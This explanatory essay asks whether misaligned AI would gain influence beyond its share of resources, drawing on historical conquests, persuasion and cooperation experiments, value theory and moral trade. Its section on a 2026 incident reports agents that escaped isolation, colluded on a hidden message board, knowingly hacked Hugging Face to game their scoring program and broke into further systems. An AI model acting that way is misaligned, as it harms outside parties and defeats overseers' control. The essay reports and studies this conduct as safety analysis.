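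These failures alone don't show that influence is proportional to resources, because the success rate depends on which groups count as having tried. If influence is proportional, an expedition with one ten-thousandth of a region's resources should win the whole region once in 10,000 attempts. Two complete victories in 100 expeditions would be 200 times that rate. But if the count also included every band of rebels, pirates or mutineers that hoped to seize a state, and there were 20,000 attempts in all, two successes would match the expected rate exactly.

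The conquests show that a party with a tiny share of resources can prevail when larger parties are fighting one another and misjudge it. Both conditions could apply to AI. Rival governments and companies might each want an AI's help against the others, as the Tlaxcaltecs wanted Spanish help against the Aztecs.

People have one advantage over the Incas because they build AI systems and can study them before the systems become powerful. Kokotajlo thinks the Aztecs would probably have crushed Cortés if they had spent the previous 20 years watching the Spaniards in the Caribbean. But observation helps only if people draw the right conclusions, and Atahualpa misjudged the Spaniards despite having plenty of reports about them.

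### When wealth fails to carry values forward

People with large resources can also have very little long-run influence. Christiano's example is a sixteenth-century noble who couldn't stop later generations from forming their own values. *The strategy-stealing assumption* suggests that a noble with cruder preferences would have had more options, such as pushing the culture in a general direction or encouraging people with similar inherited dispositions to have more children.

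Even small losses add up over many generations. If each generation kept 90% of the previous one's aims, about 3% of the original aims would remain after 33 generations, or roughly 1,000 years.

The Tlaxcaltecs are a documented example of successors changing what a ruling group stood for. Their leaders in 1519 fought Cortés, then used him against an old enemy. Later in the century, their descendants claimed that the Tlaxcaltecs had always been loyal to Spain, in order to keep some independence under Spanish rule. Carballo describes an illustration in their official history in which local people give Cortés turkeys at a place where other sources record fighting. The descendants may have privately wanted what their ancestors wanted, but they used their ancestors' reputation to serve a different policy.

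Ruling families could lose control much faster. The Inca emperor Huayna Capac had a chosen heir and the largest kingdom in the Americas, but within a few years of his death two of his other sons had fought a civil war and Pizarro had captured the winner. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk estimated that the Mongol empire grew to about 110 million people, far more than other premodern empires, and then promptly split in a war of succession. Disease and war caused much of this loss of control, so these cases are better evidence that power is hard to pass on than that values drift.

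Values drift between human generations, so no group of people alive today can expect its own values to have influence in proportion to its wealth. This drift doesn't give misaligned AI a larger share of influence, because the people who inherit the resources are still human.

An AI might avoid the noble's problem with his descendants by leaving exact copies of itself instead of heirs, but the copies would eventually fall behind newer systems. To keep up, the AI would have to build a more capable successor and make sure it had the same goals, which is a problem much like the noble's.

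People could also use machines to preserve their aims. Christiano thinks machines may come to make most decisions, and they could go on serving the people who set them up. He thinks people may well choose to let values change anyway. Fixing today's values permanently would also mean giving up the freedom to decide later, the flexibility that strategy-stealing is supposed to protect. Christiano worries more about drift if AI develops more slowly than he expects, because genetic engineering might change what people want in ways he would be less willing to accept.

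### What a fair historical test would need

A fair test of whether influence is proportional to resources would start with contests chosen without regard to who won. For each contest, historians would estimate every party's resources at the outset, including any support from home, and treat allies with separate aims as separate parties. They would then measure how far each party's aims shaped the region at a fixed later date. The choice of date could change the result. For example, Tlaxcala would look like one of the main winners of the Aztec war if influence were measured in 1521, but not if it were measured in 1600.

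The proportionality claim is about averages, so a test of it would compare average influence with average resources. Suppose 100 expeditions each had 0.1% of the resources in the region they invaded, and each won either everything or nothing. If influence were proportional to resources, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one complete conquest and a 0.5% chance of two or more. Two conquests would be strong evidence against proportionality if they were independent. The conquests of Mexico and Peru were not independent, because Pizarro had learned from Cortés and smallpox had weakened both empires.

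## Experiments and incidents with present AI systems

Unlike historians, researchers who work with AI systems can set up a contest, decide beforehand how to measure the result, and run it many times. But no AI system today owns a share of the world's resources and saves it for the distant future, so no experiment can measure how much long-run influence such a system would get. Researchers can test narrower claims, such as that AI is more persuasive than people or that AI agents cooperate easily. Either ability would undermine the strategy-stealing assumption only if people couldn't get the same benefit from their own AI.

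### How persuasive AI is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with either a person or an AI, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted about 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The persuaders included several leading models from 2025 and 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

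The AI models shifted opinions further than any group of people did.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Four of the debaters were world champions. The debaters chose the proposals as a group and did about eight hours of paid research, and the best persuaders could win £1,000. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to people.

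The fourth experiment measured donations. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Compared with the control group, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

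These effects faded. In follow-ups five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. A single conversation therefore gives an AI little lasting influence over what people think. It could still matter just before an irreversible decision, and an AI could talk to the same people repeatedly. The experiments didn't test either possibility.

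### Whether people can copy the AI's methods

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to teach the debaters to argue like the AI. They invited 43 of them back and gave them a tool that showed the AI's instructions, how far each of their conversations had moved the other person's opinion, and what the AI would have written at any point. After eight hours of coaching, the debaters made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their effect on opinions rose by only about one point, which could have been chance. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 before coaching. Each gap compares the debaters only with the AI models in the same experiment.

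The AI normally wrote almost 300 words in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers then limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders they compared, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

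The debaters could see the AI's strategy but couldn't carry it out, because nobody can type that fast. This supports Christiano's view that copying a plan by hand isn't enough and that people would need an equally capable AI of their own. A campaign with such an AI could use the same method at the same speed. In the experiments, AI had an advantage over people working alone, but no experiment tested a misaligned AI against people with an aligned one.

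However, access to persuasive AI may be unequal. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build it could decide which positions it argues for. This would give them influence even if everyone could use their products on the same terms.

### Whether it matters what the AI argues for

If both sides of a dispute have equally persuasive AI, persuasion favours one side only if its position is easier to argue for. Christiano worried that simple ideologies might be easier to argue for. In the experiments, AI was more persuasive than people on all ten policy proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. In earlier studies, AI persuaded some people to adopt conspiracy theories and others to give them up. These results suggest that AI can argue persuasively for many different causes.

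The debate experiments don't show that all causes benefit equally from AI's help. The debaters picked proposals that they expected to argue for well, so the experiments provide little evidence about positions that are hard to defend. AI's lead over people in arguing for a proposal also doesn't measure how easy the proposal is to defend. A direct test would give the same AI to two sides, have one argue for a simple ideology and the other for a more complicated set of values, and compare how many people each side persuaded.

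The results on honesty are more worrying. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. An honest persuader therefore seems to give up little persuasiveness per claim. But if persuasion depends on the number of claims, an honest persuader may run out of true ones while a dishonest one keeps inventing more. This would be an example of the advantage Carlsmith expects ruthless agents to have. The researchers didn't randomly assign some persuaders to lie, so their data can't show how large this advantage is.

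### Copies that don't cooperate

Critics of the strategy-stealing assumption also expect AI systems to be good at acting together, especially if they are copies of one another. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a public goods game, in which each player does better by keeping its money but the group does better if everyone contributes.

Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds of a game. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the agents in the group. With all seven in one group, a contributed token became 1.6 tokens for the group but returned only 0.23 to the agent that gave it. If everyone contributed everything, each agent would have 32 tokens instead of 20. The agents could also join a group whose members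 could reward and punish one another with a second allowance of 20 tokens.

| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | How often agents gave 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
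| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

People who played a similar game in 2006 contributed 18.3 tokens on average, and only Llama matched them. The five lowest results all came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. An o1-mini agent explained that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't automatically lead to cooperation and may undermine it. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. When o3-mini reasoned more, it contributed more, though the researchers could afford only one run at the highest setting and one run of o1-preview, compared with five for the other models. The extra contributions didn't make the o3-mini agents richer. At the highest setting, they earned 37 tokens a round, including the second allowance, but they could have had 40 by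 contributing nothing and not punishing one another. Each punishment took one token from the punisher and three from the target, and these losses outweighed the gains from the pool.

Seven copies of o1-mini therefore failed to cooperate, though seven strangers often do. But the copies couldn't talk to one another, and the instructions described each agent's own payoff without giving the group a goal. The game doesn't test copies that share a goal. Seven agents whose only goal was to maximize the total number of tokens would all contribute everything. The models are also from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones might play differently.

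Other experiments point to similar difficulties. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, Llama-2 and Claude-2 did well in games that reward self-interest but less well in games that require coordination. In *AI as Strategist* (2026), Mazarr had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini respond to one another's moves in strategic scenarios. He found that even models aware of the risk of escalation could be drawn into a spiral towards conflict. He calls this evidence anecdotal because he tried only a few scenarios.

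### What agents do when they know they face a copy

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four models play a repeated public goods game. Telling agents that they were playing against copies of themselves, rather than another AI agent, significantly changed how much they cooperated. Long and Teplica warn that such effects could increase or decrease cooperation in real systems, so their results don't show that copies generally help one another.

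*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) explains why similarity might help agents cooperate. Suppose two agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that treats its opponent's choice as independent of its own will cheat. But if it expects a similar opponent to match its choice with probability p, it can expect 3p points from cooperating and 5 − 4p from cheating, so cooperating is better if p is above about 71%. Two copies of one model might easily exceed that. The study varied how similar the agents were said to be and reports that such signals can make language models cooperate when they would usually cheat.

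If this works reliably, copies could cooperate without contracts, courts or the ability to read one another's code. Aligned copies could cooperate this way on people's behalf. A more serious problem for people is that an aligned AI might cooperate with a misaligned one built on the same underlying model because the two are similar. People would then lose the use of some of the resources that Christiano's calculation assumes they control. Neither study tests whether similarity can override an AI's loyalty to the people it works for.

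### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large number of AI agents cooperated without anyone planning it. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and launched tens of thousands of agents, meaning to keep each one isolated. Some of them found a way to leave messages for one another and went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study what the agents had done. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents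 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran the same internal research model, and nearly all the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for a way to trick the program that would score their work. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring program worked. An earlier Fortune report (2026) described them as looking for answers to the test. METR's account is probably more reliable on this point, because its investigators had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test and showed no sign of a plan for the long run.

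About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board never joined the attack, probably mostly because they were not there at the time. Of the 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, more than 90% joined. The number that never joined is therefore weak evidence that agents objected. The agents that joined recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but wrote in their reasoning that it would help the group's research. They also showed a general inclination to help their peers. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents, which might explain this inclination.

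### How the agents worked together

The agents organised themselves quickly. The one that started the board handed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and more computing time left. The newer agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to it. When one agent reported a breakthrough against Hugging Face, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to help.

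Some agents also ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, so that others could learn from the results. METR concluded that a lone agent couldn't have carried out some of these experiments. The agents' risk-taking is a small example of the willingness to sacrifice individual copies, which Shulman thought would make groups of brain emulations so powerful.

But many of the volunteers had little to lose. Recruiting agents looked for others that were about to run out of computing time, and in one case argued that the target had already spoiled its chances of a good score. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment later abandoned its own, more ambitious version. It estimated that this version might have at least a 20% chance of making it fail its task, and decided that the benefit to the others was too small.

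The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment. An agent could claim a file as its own, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared and the agent in charge of it didn't respond. A teammate announced that it would replace the file, waited for objections and then went ahead. When the first agent returned, it thanked the teammate. A few agents made trades. For example, two agents would each agree to look after a file that the other needed, in case one of them crashed.

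### Where coordination broke down

The same rules failed in other cases. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody answered in time. Another found that somebody had changed its files after it had asked everyone to leave them alone. Agents testing an alarm set it off by mistake and had to apologise for the confusion.

The agents also had trouble knowing who was speaking. On 13 July, one accidentally posted under another's name and triggered something nobody wanted. Agents then began using cryptographic signatures, which let a reader check that a message comes from the holder of a particular key. At least 19 agents published keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages. Signatures show who made a promise, but not whether that agent will keep it. At least one agent also seems to have acted on a signed message without checking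 the signature.

The agents wasted the most effort because of a mistake they shared. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out the answers that the scoring program would accept. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the program would also check how they had found the answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI never set up this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting what they had. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to get around it. Hadfield and Koh had warned that copies of one AI might make the same errors, and in this case the extra agents added to the wasted effort.

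By 13 July, the agents hadn't found a general way to trick the scoring program. METR found it hard to tell how much coordination had helped the agents and how much it had distracted them. No group of people attempted the same task for comparison. People would have needed far longer to exchange 70,000 messages, but they might have questioned the mistaken belief sooner.

METR's investigators worried that their analysis had exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, and they found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. The same model had also taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but couldn't rule them out.

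### Who controlled the computers

People ended the attack, but they were slow to notice it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The company paused some evaluations in early July to fix a security problem, then restarted them on 7 July. By the next day, agents were messaging one another again.

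Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but thinks something outside the agents' control probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI later deactivated the research model and restricted access to it. OpenAI says agents also broke into more of its own systems after 13 July, so locking them out of Hugging Face didn't stop the break-ins.

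The agents were also working under weaker safeguards than usual. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the protections in OpenAI's public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. If so, the incident is weak evidence that agents could do as much against a company that was watching for them, because people had switched off some of the defences.

Unlike the AI in Christiano's example, the agents in this incident owned nothing. They used computing time on OpenAI's machines, which OpenAI could take away at any time. They could leave notes for later agents, and a later group rediscovered the board and started using its signatures. But they couldn't use what they had learned to buy more computers, or keep running once their time was up. An AI with its own income and hardware would be much harder to stop, but the incident provides no evidence about how easily an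 AI could acquire them.

The agents' goal also made cooperation unusually easy. If one agent on the message board found a way to trick the scoring program, all the others could use it without leaving less for anyone else, so they never had to divide their gains. A coalition that won control of land, energy or galaxies would have to divide them, and in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, allies turn on one another at that stage.

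## From shares of influence to the value of the future

How much a share of the galaxies is worth depends on how value grows with resources. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, says people could eventually affect about 20 billion galaxies. In Christiano's example, people would get 19.8 billion of these and the misaligned AI 200 million. If the shares were reversed, people would have 200 million, which might be a terrible loss or nearly as good as having them all.

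### What 99% or 1% is worth

Suppose a future in which people use every galaxy well is worth 100%, and an empty universe is worth 0%. The simplest view is that value is proportional to the resources people control, so controlling 1% of the galaxies is worth 1%.

Another view is that value levels off as a share of the galaxies grows, because the first few flourishing worlds matter much more than later ones. Suppose, for example, that a share s is worth s/(s + 0.0001). A ten-thousandth of the galaxies then secures half of all possible value, and 1% secures 99%.

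The AI might also fill its share with something bad, such as suffering. The last row of the table assumes that value is proportional to resources and that one galaxy filled with harm outweighs ten good galaxies. The other rows assume that the AI's share has no value.

| View | People have 99% | People have 1% | People have a 1% chance of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value is proportional to resources | 99% | 1% | 1% |
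| Value levels off | Over 99.9% | 99% | 1% |
| The AI's share does harm | 89% | −989% | −989% |

If value levels off, a guaranteed 1% share is about 99 times as good as a 1% chance of everything, and even slightly better than a 99% chance of everything. The proportionality claim treats a guaranteed share and an equal chance of everything alike. People who think value levels off should therefore care a lot about whether the contest ends in a division or with a single winner. Secure property and trade tend to produce a division, whereas a successful first strike leaves the loser with nothing.

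### Whether value levels off

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an intuitive case that value levels off as resources grow. It describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with very little suffering. Few people would swap a guarantee of this for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. But if value were proportional to resources, they should accept the gamble, because the utopia uses only a tiny part of the universe.

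On the other side, the philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013) argued that views on which additional lives have diminishing value face extreme difficulties. He also acknowledged that the simplest alternative has a problem, which he called fanaticism. That alternative implies that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however tiny, is better than a guarantee of a finitely good one.

Forethought accepts the intuition about the utopia but doubts that it supports levelling off. The universe probably contains many other civilisations too far away for us to meet. If the value of the whole universe levels off, people can add only a tiny amount to a huge total, and over such a small range the curve is almost a straight line. A small human share is worth nearly as much as a large one only if the value that people add levels off.

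Someone unsure which view is right could average across them. In one of Forethought's examples, the common-sense utopia is worth 0.01% of the best future on one view and 80% on each of two others, so with equal confidence in all three, it is worth about 53%. But this average arbitrarily assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views. Forethought thinks the more plausible ways of comparing the views give extra weight to those on which value keeps growing.

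Harm complicates the case for levelling off. With the formula above, 1% of the galaxies is enough to achieve 99% of the possible good. If bad things follow the same curve and we count them separately, 1% is also enough to cause 99% of the possible harm. If people then held 99% of the galaxies and the AI used the rest for harm, people would end up with about 1% of the attainable value.

One way to avoid this is to subtract the bad from the good before applying the curve, which would leave people with over 99.9%. Forethought objects that tiny changes would then matter too much. A million galaxies of good and a million of bad would cancel out, and adding one happy solar system would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

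### Whether people would use their share well

Even full control of the universe isn't worth much if its owners waste it. As Dai pointed out, flexible influence leads to a good outcome only if people later use it well.

In one of Forethought's models, the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1. With five factors at 0.5 each, the future is worth about 3% of the best possible one. Losing 1% of resources to an AI hardly changes this figure, but raising one factor from 0.5 to 0.6 increases it by a fifth. If the model is roughly right, people who keep 99% of resources could lose more value through their own mistakes than through the AI's share.

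In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill doubt that becoming wiser and richer will be enough for people to correct such mistakes. People agree today about health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any goal. With more advanced technology, someone who values pleasure and someone who values people getting what they want might create completely different kinds of lives.

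Wealth doesn't reliably make people generous either. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income. MacAskill now thinks that if humanity survives, the future will achieve 5% to 10% of its potential value in expectation, up from his earlier estimate of less than 1%.

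Dai also worried about influence that people lose before they understand its importance. He called Christiano's treatment of the AI's one-time advantage from saving "too glib," because people might conclude on reflection that they should have given the long run much more weight.

Suppose people devote only a hundredth of their 99% of resources to influencing the long run, while the AI devotes all of its 1%. People then contribute 0.99% and the AI 1%, so the AI has about half of the influence. Even if its share never grows again, people lose half of the universe. They lose half of the attainable value if value is proportional to resources, but almost none if value levels off as resources increase. Christiano replied that he was also worried about people not understanding or caring about the long-term future.

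### What a misaligned AI might do with its share

A misaligned AI might create some value by accident. Almost any ambitious plan involves gaining knowledge and building complex things. If these are good in themselves, an AI that pursues them only as a means to other goals will still produce some good.

This possibility matters most when the AI has the larger share. Suppose its galaxies are a tenth as good as galaxies that people use well. With 1% of the galaxies, the AI adds 0.1 percentage points to the value of the future. With 99%, it adds 9.9 points, almost ten times as much as people add with the remaining 1%.

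Forethought expects that pursuing other goals will produce far less of something as a by-product than aiming for it directly would. For example, a person who loves books for their own sake will own more of them than one who only wants to be well read. The gap could be enormous if the best uses of a galaxy are far better than ordinary ones.

An AI might also come to share the values that people would reach after long reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt the common assumption that humans would converge on the same values while AIs would not. They think human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to the same best use of the universe. If people do converge, it will probably be because many kinds of minds would reach the same view through better arguments or the nature of good experiences. The AI's share might then be nearly as good as the human one. If people don't converge, each person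 may regard most other people's galaxies as largely wasted, as well as the AI's.

This reasoning is strongest for someone with very exacting standards. People who would be satisfied with a future of happy, free lives can expect other people to create many more such lives than a paperclip maximiser would. An AI could also work out what is good and still not care about it.

### What would survive pure competition

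An agent's values may have less effect on the future if competition forces everyone to behave alike. Carlsmith fears that constant selection for growth and power would remove anything inefficient, including consciousness. Such selection would occur if agents had to keep up with competitors that have locust-like values.

The usual argument for this fear is that two different things come apart when everyone optimises for only one of them. Power and goodness may go together today, but agents that select only for power will eventually find ways to get it without goodness. Carlsmith questioned whether this applies to everything people value:

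- **Consciousness** might come with any mind that can model the world and itself. If so, a competitive world would contain a great deal of it, because agents would need to be intelligent to build spaceships and defeat rivals.
- **Pleasure** might come from getting what one wants, but Carlsmith was less hopeful about this.
- **Beauty** sometimes results from efficient design, as in a gazelle. Carlsmith didn't find missiles beautiful, and he wasn't impressed by factories.
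- **Cooperation** is useful among agents that need one another, but this gives the strong no reason to be kind to the weak.

A competitive world might also be more varied than one full of paperclips, since agents would keep adapting to one another. Carlsmith compared it to nature, which some people admire and others consider full of suffering. He thought people shouldn't simply allow unrestricted competition, because it could plausibly be very bad.

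One audience member suggested that competition could reward goodness, as markets reward companies that give people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve those who can pay. Unconscious agents that wanted staples and paperclips could trade successfully without creating anything of value.

Researchers also disagree about what competition does to human welfare. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* describes a talk by Morgan MacInnes, who argued that competitive pressure sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell replied that with only two states, there is an equilibrium in which both maintain welfare. The long-run outcome may therefore depend on the number of competitors as well as their values.

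### Trading with groups that want different things

Groups with different values can trade instead of competing for every galaxy. In a moral trade, each side does something the other considers important, and both regard the result as an improvement. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Research on Moral Trade* (2015) credits the philosopher Toby Ord with research on the idea. *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc 2025), an early draft, treats the idea formally and argues that even people on opposite sides of the abortion debate could make such trades.

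In Forethought's example, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about littering, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops dropping litter. On a larger scale, one group might want a common-sense utopia and another might want as many happy lives as possible. If the first group took the Milky Way and the second took every other galaxy, both could get almost everything they wanted.

People could make a similar deal with a misaligned AI. An AI that wants paperclips has no reason to prefer our galaxy to a distant one of equal size, so it could leave people the places they value in return for more matter elsewhere. *Agenda*, an undated proposal for trading with partly misaligned AIs, argues that mutually beneficial deals may be possible with a large class of them, but that the necessary infrastructure is missing.

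Two groups can also share resources if one project satisfies both. Suppose a group that values happiness and a group that values wisdom each own half of the galaxies. If they pool their galaxies to build a society that is 80% as good as possible by each group's standard, both do better than they would by using their halves separately. If the best compromise were only 30% as good by each standard, both would do better separately. Forethought expects compromises to work badly between groups that each want as much as possible of something very specific. Similar values don't necessarily help, since two religious groups might agree that worship matters most but want to worship different gods.

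Some trades are possible only while the outcome is uncertain. Suppose people have a 1% chance of winning everything and think value levels off as they gain more galaxies, while an AI wants as many paperclips as possible. People could trade their chance of winning for a guaranteed 0.9% of the galaxies. The AI's expected share would rise from 99% to 99.1%, and people would be far better off. Once the contest was over, the winner would have no reason to agree to this trade.

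Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that waiting until people have reflected could rule out many deals of this kind. That is a disadvantage of keeping influence flexible, but a group that makes a deal early may later discover that it traded away something it valued. Enforcement is another obstacle. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* points out that courts applying common law typically won't enforce contracts over future income, so the parties might need AI systems to settle disputes and enforce the terms.

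Trade also requires a partner with something to offer, so a dictator who took everything would have little reason to trade with groups that have better values. A majority could cause similar damage by banning what a minority values most. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which someone who values only pleasure might see as a ban on the best goods available.

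### How threats could undo the gains

An agent that can trade with others can also threaten them. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

A threat to create suffering can do more damage than a threat to destroy the world, because destruction reduces the value of the future to zero, while suffering can push it below zero. This makes the disagreement point even worse for anyone who cares about that suffering. People with humane values are easy to threaten in this way and may be unwilling to make similar threats. They could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried out a threat.

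If someone carried out a threat, a small amount of harm could outweigh a lot of good. If value follows the levelling-off formula and good and bad are counted separately, an agent that used a ten-thousandth of the galaxies for harm would cancel half of the possible value. If value is instead proportional to resources and harm weighs ten times as much as good, the same threat would cancel only about 0.1%.

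Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if people can prevent such threats, trade would probably lead to a mostly great future on views where value levels off as resources grow. They are less hopeful if value keeps growing, because groups are then less likely to find compromises that satisfy them all. They recommend trying hard to prevent threats, even if this is expensive. But they haven't studied the subject closely, and they note that researchers publish little about it because discussing threats can make them more likely.

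### If misaligned AI has the majority

Even if misaligned AI controlled almost everything, people might still live well if it cared about them slightly, because they would need so little. A single galaxy is one 20-billionth of the total, and a common-sense utopia could fit in one solar system. An AI that valued human survival even a tiny bit might be willing to give up that much.

How much the AI must care about people depends on the share of resources they need. In Mohseni's first example, people needed a tenth of all resources, so the AI had to put a weight of at least 0.94 on their payoff. If they needed only a millionth, a weight well under 0.001 would be enough.

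A slight preference for human welfare might not protect people. The AI might care about something that only resembles human welfare, or satisfy its preference by keeping a few people in a small enclosure. It might also have many other slight preferences that conflict with leaving Earth alone. Early in the AI's expansion, Earth could be most of what it controls, and people could still try to stop it or build a rival. Sparing them then would require the AI to give up much more and take more risk than it would after reaching other stars. An AI with no concern for people would need some other reason to spare them, such as a promise it had to keep.

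Humanity could also survive without having influence. Forethought considers a scenario in which a misaligned AI disempowers humanity but conserves our species, as people have conserved giant pandas. It counts this as an existential catastrophe if the rest of the future has almost no value. A reserve that the AI could take back at any time would give people far less than the secure 1% in the example above.

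How bad this would be depends again on whether value levels off. A happy human civilisation around one star might achieve most of what matters to someone with common-sense values, but almost none of what matters to someone who wants flourishing life throughout the universe. A participant in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warned against thinking of a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value as barren. A world like ours but without any harm or pain might be such a future.

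### What to do about it

Christiano's main recommendation is to make aligned AI competitive. He thinks people can solve alignment partly because it requires less than building a system that knows what the ideal future looks like. Keeping misaligned AI's share small would also preserve the majority's power to stop it. If value is proportional to resources, every percentage point of resources matters equally.

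Dai thought people should consider other approaches if they can't make strategy-stealing work. One would be for world governments to coordinate to prevent misaligned AI. Another would be for one group to gain a large enough advantage to take over the world and prevent misaligned AI by itself. The second approach would be a gamble on that group's values, and it could leave everyone else with nothing to trade.

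Coordination has risks too. In an example from Forethought, a strong world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction but make every later period 5% less valuable by reducing diversity and entrenching authoritarian rule. The future would have 99% of its full value in expectation without the government and 95% with it. People should prefer the government only if the extinction risk it removed were above 5%. A high risk from misaligned AI could therefore justify controls that would be a mistake if the risk were small.

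Carlsmith would accept some of that risk and restrict the most destructive kinds of competition. He compares the danger of restricting too much to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him. A government might also fail to control rivalry within its own ranks. Its restrictions might leave a civilisation too weak to face competitive aliens, though Carlsmith guesses there are none close enough to matter. He concludes that people need the right mix of freedom and control.

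Some groups would be almost fully satisfied with a tiny part of the universe, so Forethought also recommends that whoever controls the rest give them that part. This recommendation depends less on who wins. People could try to secure such guarantees now, while nobody knows who will need them.
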